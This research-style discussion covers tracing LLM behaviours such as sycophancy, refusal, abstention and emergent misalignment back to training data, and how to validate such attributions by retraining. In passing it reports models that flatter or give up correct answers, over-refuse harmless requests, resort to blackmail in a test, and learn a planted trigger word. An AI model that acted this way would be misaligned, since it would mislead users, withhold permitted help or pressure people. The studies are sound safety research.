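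Rehani and colleagues' work shows that statistical filtering can change which parts of a construct a scale covers. They began with 30 statements about a chatbot in nine categories, including hedging and insincerity. In their first study, the chatbots hardly ever disagreed with users, so the two statements about disagreement had poor statistics and were dropped. The researchers restored eight statements that they considered theoretically important and repeated the study with chatbots that did disagree. "Disagreed with A's points" was then one of the best indicators (a low rating suggests sycophancy). The final scale has eight statements, including this one, and covers uncritical agreement, eagerness to please and excitement, but not hedging or insincerity.

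A developer who removes every probe example that doesn't correlate with the rest could make the same mistake. The lack of correlation may only mean that the training data contains too few documents that affect that example.

Averaging has the opposite problem of combining behaviours that may be separate. Vennemeyer and colleagues computed activation directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and flattery. In the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter model, the two kinds of agreement had almost the same direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.99), but by layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. Flattery's similarity to each kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 throughout. Steering along one direction changed the corresponding behaviour and left the other two mostly unchanged.

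Separate directions for agreement and flattery are a good reason to rank the documents for each behaviour before averaging. If the two rankings are very different, an average may put documents that moderately affect both behaviours above the main causes of either. Separate directions don't prove that the behaviours came from separate documents, however, since one collection of fawning conversations could teach a model both to agree and to flatter.

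A probe set also can't trace a behaviour that nobody has thought of. In the OLMo 3 work, Goodfire instead searched the preference data for likely changes in behaviour without defining them first. According to Ai2, Goodfire found that training had made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

### Reporting the probe set

An attribution report should name the behaviour as narrowly as the probe set represents it. Xiao and Aranguri's ranking concerns compliance with harmful requests that include a formatting instruction, so calling it a ranking for "harmfulness" would mislead readers. The table lists the other information readers need, with invented entries for the sycophancy set.

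| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition and exclusions | Shifts towards the user's view or self-image at the cost of accuracy; excludes warmth, correct agreement and response to new evidence |
| Coverage | Eight forms, five subjects, four formats; English only |
| Selection | 1,600 candidates; 700 left after the knowledge check, 160 after checks of the contrasts and the judge's scores |
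| Source of the answers | 131 pairs from the model under study, 29 written by hand |
| Readout and weights | Margin or centred judge scores; standardised for each example, then averaged within and across forms |
| Judge | Model, full instructions, and agreement with four people on 80 answers |
| Reliability | 0.88 for new examples of the same kind, 0.61 for new subjects |
| Influential or flagged examples | Three flagged for list format; two rewritten, one kept, with the reason |
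| Changes after seeing the ranking | One duplicate removed; results with and without it |

The report should include the examples, or offer them on request if they are dangerous to publish. It should also give the results for each form, because a combined rate may not show where a change came from. When Gupta and colleagues moved the formatting instruction in SycEval, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave up correct answers fell from 54.7% to 42.8%, while the rate at which it accepted users' correct objections hardly changed. The combined rate fell by only 5.1 percentage points.

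## What does removing the attributed data and retraining show?

The most direct check on an attribution is to remove the documents it ranks highest, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour weakens. Psychometricians would call the retrained model's behaviour a criterion, an outside result that the scores should predict. This test doesn't require trusting the approximations behind the influence scores, but the developer still has to choose the examples that measure the behaviour after retraining, and a poor choice can make the test worthless.

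### Testing on new kinds of example

Suppose a probe set consists of hostile answers written as numbered lists, and harmless lists rank highest in the training data. A model retrained without those lists writes fewer lists of any kind. Its rate of hostile lists might fall from 30% to 12% while its rate of hostile prose stays at 30%. Testing it on the original probe examples, or on new ones of the same pattern, confirms only that the ranking fits its own probe set, but a developer who runs only that test will conclude that the attribution found the source of the hostility. The test examples therefore have to come from families not used in the attribution, with other formats, subjects and authors.

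Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, traced abstention, the habit of declining questions that nobody can answer reliably. Most of their 300 probe examples were questions with no known answer or a false premise. They rewrote the answers in the top-ranked training examples as abstentions, retrained, and tested the models on separate questions of several kinds. Abstention rose most on the two kinds that made up most of the probe set, and much less on subjective questions or questions with missing context. The ranking evidently traced abstention on those two kinds of question more than abstention in general.

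Their attribution of safety refusals had the opposite fault. After the same treatment, OLMo 2 7B refused more harmful requests, but its score on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, fell from 0.516 to 0.252. Rewriting random examples instead left the score at 0.504. Luo and colleagues suspect their probe examples for refusal were too broad a mixture. If they had tested only on harmful requests, the attribution would have looked like a clear success.

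### Random removal and repeated training

Training on less data can weaken a behaviour whichever documents are missing, so the developer also needs to remove the same number at random in a separate run. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) removed 244 of 1,000 training examples based on a forecast of the misalignment they would cause. This worked better than random removal for two models, but random removal worked better for GPT-4.1, and a second, independent selection gave the same result.

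One training run for each condition isn't enough either. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a model learns destructive behaviour from another model's apparently harmless work records. Removing one of the 1,200 records raised the measured rate of that behaviour in one run from 8.8% to 27.8%. A single record is unlikely to have suppressed the behaviour that much, so most of the difference is probably due to chance.

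### Seven behaviours of OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee ran the test on seven behaviours in the 2026 post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They took the OLMo 3 7B base model, which had not yet been fine-tuned as an assistant, and trained a small set of added parameters on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the original fine-tuning data. The behaviours were using bold and other structured formatting, giving "on the one hand" answers, referring to ethical theories, leaning liberal, giving answers friendly to the Chinese government, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while suggesting an alternative. For each behaviour, a judge model scored answers to 100 questions.

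They ranked the training examples in four ways:

- EK-FAC estimated each example's influence on the behaviour.
- A linear classifier on activations, trained on answers written to show the behaviour or its opposite, scored each example.
- An activation method compared two changes caused by fine-tuning: the change in the model's activations on the example, and the average change on prompts that bring out the behaviour.
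- A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each example and rated how much it might encourage the behaviour.

Removing the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples and retraining clearly beat random removal only for refusal. Fifty examples, about 0.2% of the total, combine "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern", yet the model still told users that their feelings were valid after it was retrained without 2,500 top-ranked examples. Removing the asterisks that mark bold text in the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text.

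Besides refusal, removal appeared to work for only one behaviour, ethical theories. Retraining without the examples that the classifier chose for ethical theories lowered that behaviour a lot, but the retrained model also scored like the base model on all the other behaviours. The training run had gone badly, which Rosser and Lee could see only because they measured all seven behaviours on every model.

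The judge that ranked the examples used the same scoring guide as the judge that graded the answers. This overlap would have made a positive result less convincing, but it makes the null results more surprising, because the ranking and the test shared a definition of the behaviour.

### A control with a known cause

To check that their methods could work, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture causes emergent misalignment, but training on the harmless half alone does not. They then used each method to select 6,000 documents to remove.

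| Choice of documents | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Linear classifier on activations | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Judge model | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| The known source of each document | 100.0% | 0.00% |

EK-FAC did barely better than random removal. The rates come from at most 800 answers each, so the standard error of the difference between them is about 1.7 percentage points, nearly as large as the difference itself. EK-FAC also removed more of the bad advice than the activation method did, but misalignment after retraining was still twice as high. Either the retraining results are noisy, or the bad advice that EK-FAC left in was more harmful than what it removed. Paulo and colleagues did find that some pieces of bad advice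 contribute much more than others.

The control is easier than the real task in one respect, because anyone who reads the documents can tell risky financial advice from ordinary chat. It also removed half the data, while the main experiment removed at most a quarter. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) found that the amount removed matters a great deal. Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on a similar mixture with bad medical advice, then either deleted a random part of that advice or replaced it with correct answers to the same questions. The table shows the rate of misaligned answers, averaged over three runs.

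| Share of the bad advice changed | Deleted | Replaced with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The bad advice is certainly the cause here, but deleting half of it barely helps because the model learns the same thing from the other half. A perfect attribution could therefore fail a retraining test that removes 10% or 25% of the data. This can't easily explain the result on users' feelings, though, because the obvious candidates there would all fit into the top 10%.

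### Did the attribution fail?

The control makes it quite plausible that EK-FAC failed. The judge and the classifier passed the control but still found nothing for six of the seven behaviours, so a poor approximation of the influence function can't fully explain the null results. The judge and the classifier may still have missed documents that teach a behaviour without resembling it.

Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested attribution on causes of that kind in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* A model with a favourite animal generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists acquired the same favourite. EK-FAC sorted the lists well for a preference for dogs in Qwen2.5-3B, much less well for elephants in the same model, and with almost no success for most animals in OLMo 3 7B. When the researchers scored individual tokens, probe examples with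 one-word replies naming the animal gave a stronger signal than those with longer replies, but this advantage disappeared when they scored whole lists. They found no consistent explanation for these differences.

Luo and colleagues found evidence that a ranking can be informative even when removing the top-ranked examples has little effect. In four models, deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects on abstention, some in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in the same examples had strong effects, larger than those of rewriting answers in random examples. This suggests that the top-ranked prompts do matter for abstention, but the influence scores failed to predict the effect of changing an example's weight, which is what they are supposed to do.

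### A cause spread over the whole dataset

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe a behaviour that clearly comes from the training data but not from any particular part of it. They measured how often OLMo 3 7B gives up a correct answer when the user objects. Preference training raised the rate from 12% to 32%. Of about 260,000 training pairs, only 11 involve a user correcting a fact, and none of those shows the model wrongly giving in.

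Removing up to 60,000 pairs had little effect, even though Blank and colleagues chose them with the method that had removed 63% of the fault in OLMo 2. Training on 75,000 randomly chosen pairs was enough to produce the full behaviour. In one set of pairs, a large model that often gives in to users had written the preferred answers, and a small model that rarely does had written the rejected ones. When Blank and colleagues used only these pairs and swapped the preferred and rejected answers, however, the rate of the behaviour fell from 35% to 0.6%. Across 15 such pairings of models, the ratio of the two models' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in what the trained model learned.

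Here a null result from removal is correct because no small set of documents is responsible for the behaviour, but the data may still be harmful.

### A behaviour the base model already had

Rosser and Lee favour another explanation for most of the behaviours they studied. OLMo 3 had already trained on instructions and worked-out reasoning before fine-tuning, and may have learned from them what an assistant is like. Fine-tuning would then only have brought out this character, which almost any assistant-like examples could do.

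Their strongest evidence is that training on coding problems alone, or on reasoning and science problems alone, brought out most of the behaviours. This isn't conclusive, because the coding answers could also teach the behaviours in some diffuse way. So they cut off the fully fine-tuned model's answers just before a behaviour appeared and let the base model continue. It continued much as the fine-tuned model did, except for refusal and validating feelings. But the opening of an answer may already lead towards the behaviour, so this test probably overstates what the base model would do unprompted.

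The researchers also repeated part of the experiment starting from an earlier version of OLMo 3 that hadn't yet seen the assistant-like data. If the assistant-like data had taught the behaviours, removing the attributed data during fine-tuning should work better on this version. It did work somewhat better, mainly for validating feelings.

Vetter and colleagues report something similar for emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Boosting a single feature in an aligned model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned, so the capacity for the behaviour existed before the bad examples. But removing all the bad examples removes the misalignment, so specific training examples can still trigger a behaviour that training merely draws out.

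For some traits, the answers in the fine-tuning data clearly matter. Google DeepMind's 2026 post *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* traces two odd traits of Gemini 3 Flash: doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. Training its base model on 10,000 of OLMo's prompts produced both traits when another Gemini model had written the answers, but not with OLMo's own answers. Using OLMo's answers for just the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date removed the confusion about dates, while dropping those prompts had almost no effect. The same happened with blackmail and 540 prompts that involved role play. The researchers think that related behaviour in the remaining answers still produces the trait when the prompts are dropped, but they don't know how. The model may learn from milder versions of the trait, or it may infer from the other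 answers what kind of assistant it is and adopt the trait as part of that character.

Refusal behaved differently from Rosser and Lee's other six behaviours throughout. Training on coding problems alone didn't raise it, removing the top-ranked examples lowered it, and adding the top 25% to the coding problems restored it. A behaviour with a local cause should show this pattern.

### Questions that partly measured something else

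The base model often goes off topic instead of answering. Rosser and Lee had a judge check whether each response was usable as an assistant's reply. The base model passed 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after their fine-tuning and 98% for the published OLMo 3 assistant.

Suppose 60% of usable answers present both sides of an issue, before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has then only taught the model to give usable answers more often, but the share of all its answers that present both sides rises from 8.7% to 29.4%, as if the tendency had more than tripled. In Messick's terms, differences in the ability to give a usable answer are construct-irrelevant variance.

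The base model's scores moved towards the fine-tuned model's for every behaviour when Rosser and Lee compared only usable answers, or started the base model's reasoning with "Okay," to keep it on track. The gap disappeared for some behaviours, but a reasonable gap remained for bold formatting, refusal and validating feelings, the three that coding problems brought out least. The comparison is rough because only about 15 of 100 answers (14.5%) were usable for a typical behaviour, and as few as 4 for one.

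This problem could also have spoiled the attribution through a fault in the readout. The activation method's direction is the average change in activations that fine-tuning caused on the test behaviour's prompts. If the main change was that the model started answering, the direction mostly represents answering, and the method ranks highest the documents that best teach the model to answer.

### Why a null result says less than a positive one

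If removing the attributed documents changes the model's behaviour more than removing random ones, over several runs and on new families of examples, then the attributed documents contributed to what those examples measure. A diffuse or built-in behaviour would not give that result. The developer could still have misnamed the disposition, because the new families may share a confound with the old ones. Other documents may also contribute just as much.

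A null result is consistent with all four explanations, and also with redundancy in the training data. If 4,000 documents teach flattery and any 1,000 are enough for the model to learn it, a model retrained without the top 2,500 will still learn to flatter, even if the ranking is perfect.

The estimate may also just be imprecise. Epifano set a margin in advance for what would count as no effect, and called a result "equivalent" only if the whole confidence interval lay within it. Deleting a quarter of the bad medical advice changed the rate by −1.7 points, with an interval from −5.4 to 2.0. The margin was 1.85 points either way, so Epifano calls this result "unresolved". The interval was narrow enough to conclude that the deletion made no real difference only on a second model, Gemma 4 12B.

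### A planted cause in reinforcement learning

A failed attribution is much easier to interpret when researchers have planted the cause themselves. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* introduces BehaviorTrace, a set of tools for testing attribution in online reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for answers it has just written. The experiment rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B for replying to the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". In an earlier, closely matched version, training without the rewarded answers lowered the rate of this behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen answers had no effect in any run.

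The behaviour did have a local cause, but attribution mostly failed to find it. Targeted methods identified the responsible training steps more than four times as well as chance, but ranking the steps by gradient size, without any probe example, did equally well or better in two of three runs. In this kind of training, a group of answers with equal rewards produces no update, and the planted reward made the rewards unequal. Large gradients therefore marked the steps where the model was learning, regardless of what it learned.

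When the test used single answers instead of steps, the result depended on which answers were sampled. For one model, the method had a 62% chance of ranking an answer with the behaviour above one without it, but only a 53% chance when the model wrote a fresh set of answers.

Where the behaviour appeared in the probe example also mattered. When "QZXBT" appeared where the model used it, the cosine similarities in the three runs between its gradient and that of the trigger word in training were 0.11 to 0.30. When the experimenter put it at the start of a reply, the similarities were between −0.11 and 0.00. The experiment covers one small model and one planted word, but it clearly shows that an artificial probe example can miss a real cause.

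### Separating a bad probe set from a missing cause

To tell the two apart, the developer has to look for a local cause without using the probe set. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) do this for grammar and facts in *Under the Influence*. They train one model on all the data and another without the sentences that contain a given construction or fact. They test whether attribution finds those sentences only if the first model masters the construction or fact and the second doesn't. On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact.

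For a disposition, nobody knows in advance which documents to leave out. The following procedure combines their approach with Google DeepMind's swaps, and as a whole has no published precedent:

1. Write test questions from families that the attribution won't use, and check that the models before and after training both give enough usable answers.
2. Divide the training data into blocks by source, subject and format. For each block, replace its answers with those of a model that lacks the behaviour, and retrain several times. Do the same with random sets of equal size.
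3. Run the attribution, replace the answers in the top-ranked documents in the same way, and retrain.

The random sets in step 2 are essential because correct answers can reduce misalignment whichever questions they address. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad advice and added correct answers to other medical questions, misalignment fell to 23.1%, about halfway between the results of only deleting the advice and of correcting it.

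| A block matters more than random sets | The top-ranked documents do | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The behaviour has a local cause, and the ranking probably found it |
| Yes | No | The ranking missed a local cause |
| No | Yes | The cause is local but scattered across the blocks |
| No | No | There may be no local cause |

If the ranking missed a cause confined to one block of training data, the developer should keep the attribution method and try a second, independently written probe set. If the new ranking picks out that block, the first probe set was the problem. If it doesn't, the method is the most likely problem, and the developer can test whether it works on this model at all by planting a known cause in the training data and checking whether the method finds it.

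If neither replacement changes the behaviour, the developer can replace all the answers. If the behaviour then disappears, the model learned it from answers spread through the data. If it persists, the base model probably had it already, or the prompts alone are enough to bring it out.

With 20 blocks, step 2 takes 120 training runs, three for each block and an equal number for random controls. Rosser and Lee found that retraining took most of their resources even with a much smaller model, and Dai and colleagues used about 5,700 GPU-hours to validate their grammar attributions by retraining. Starting with four or five large blocks and dividing only those that matter would avoid most of the runs but could miss a small cause inside a large block.
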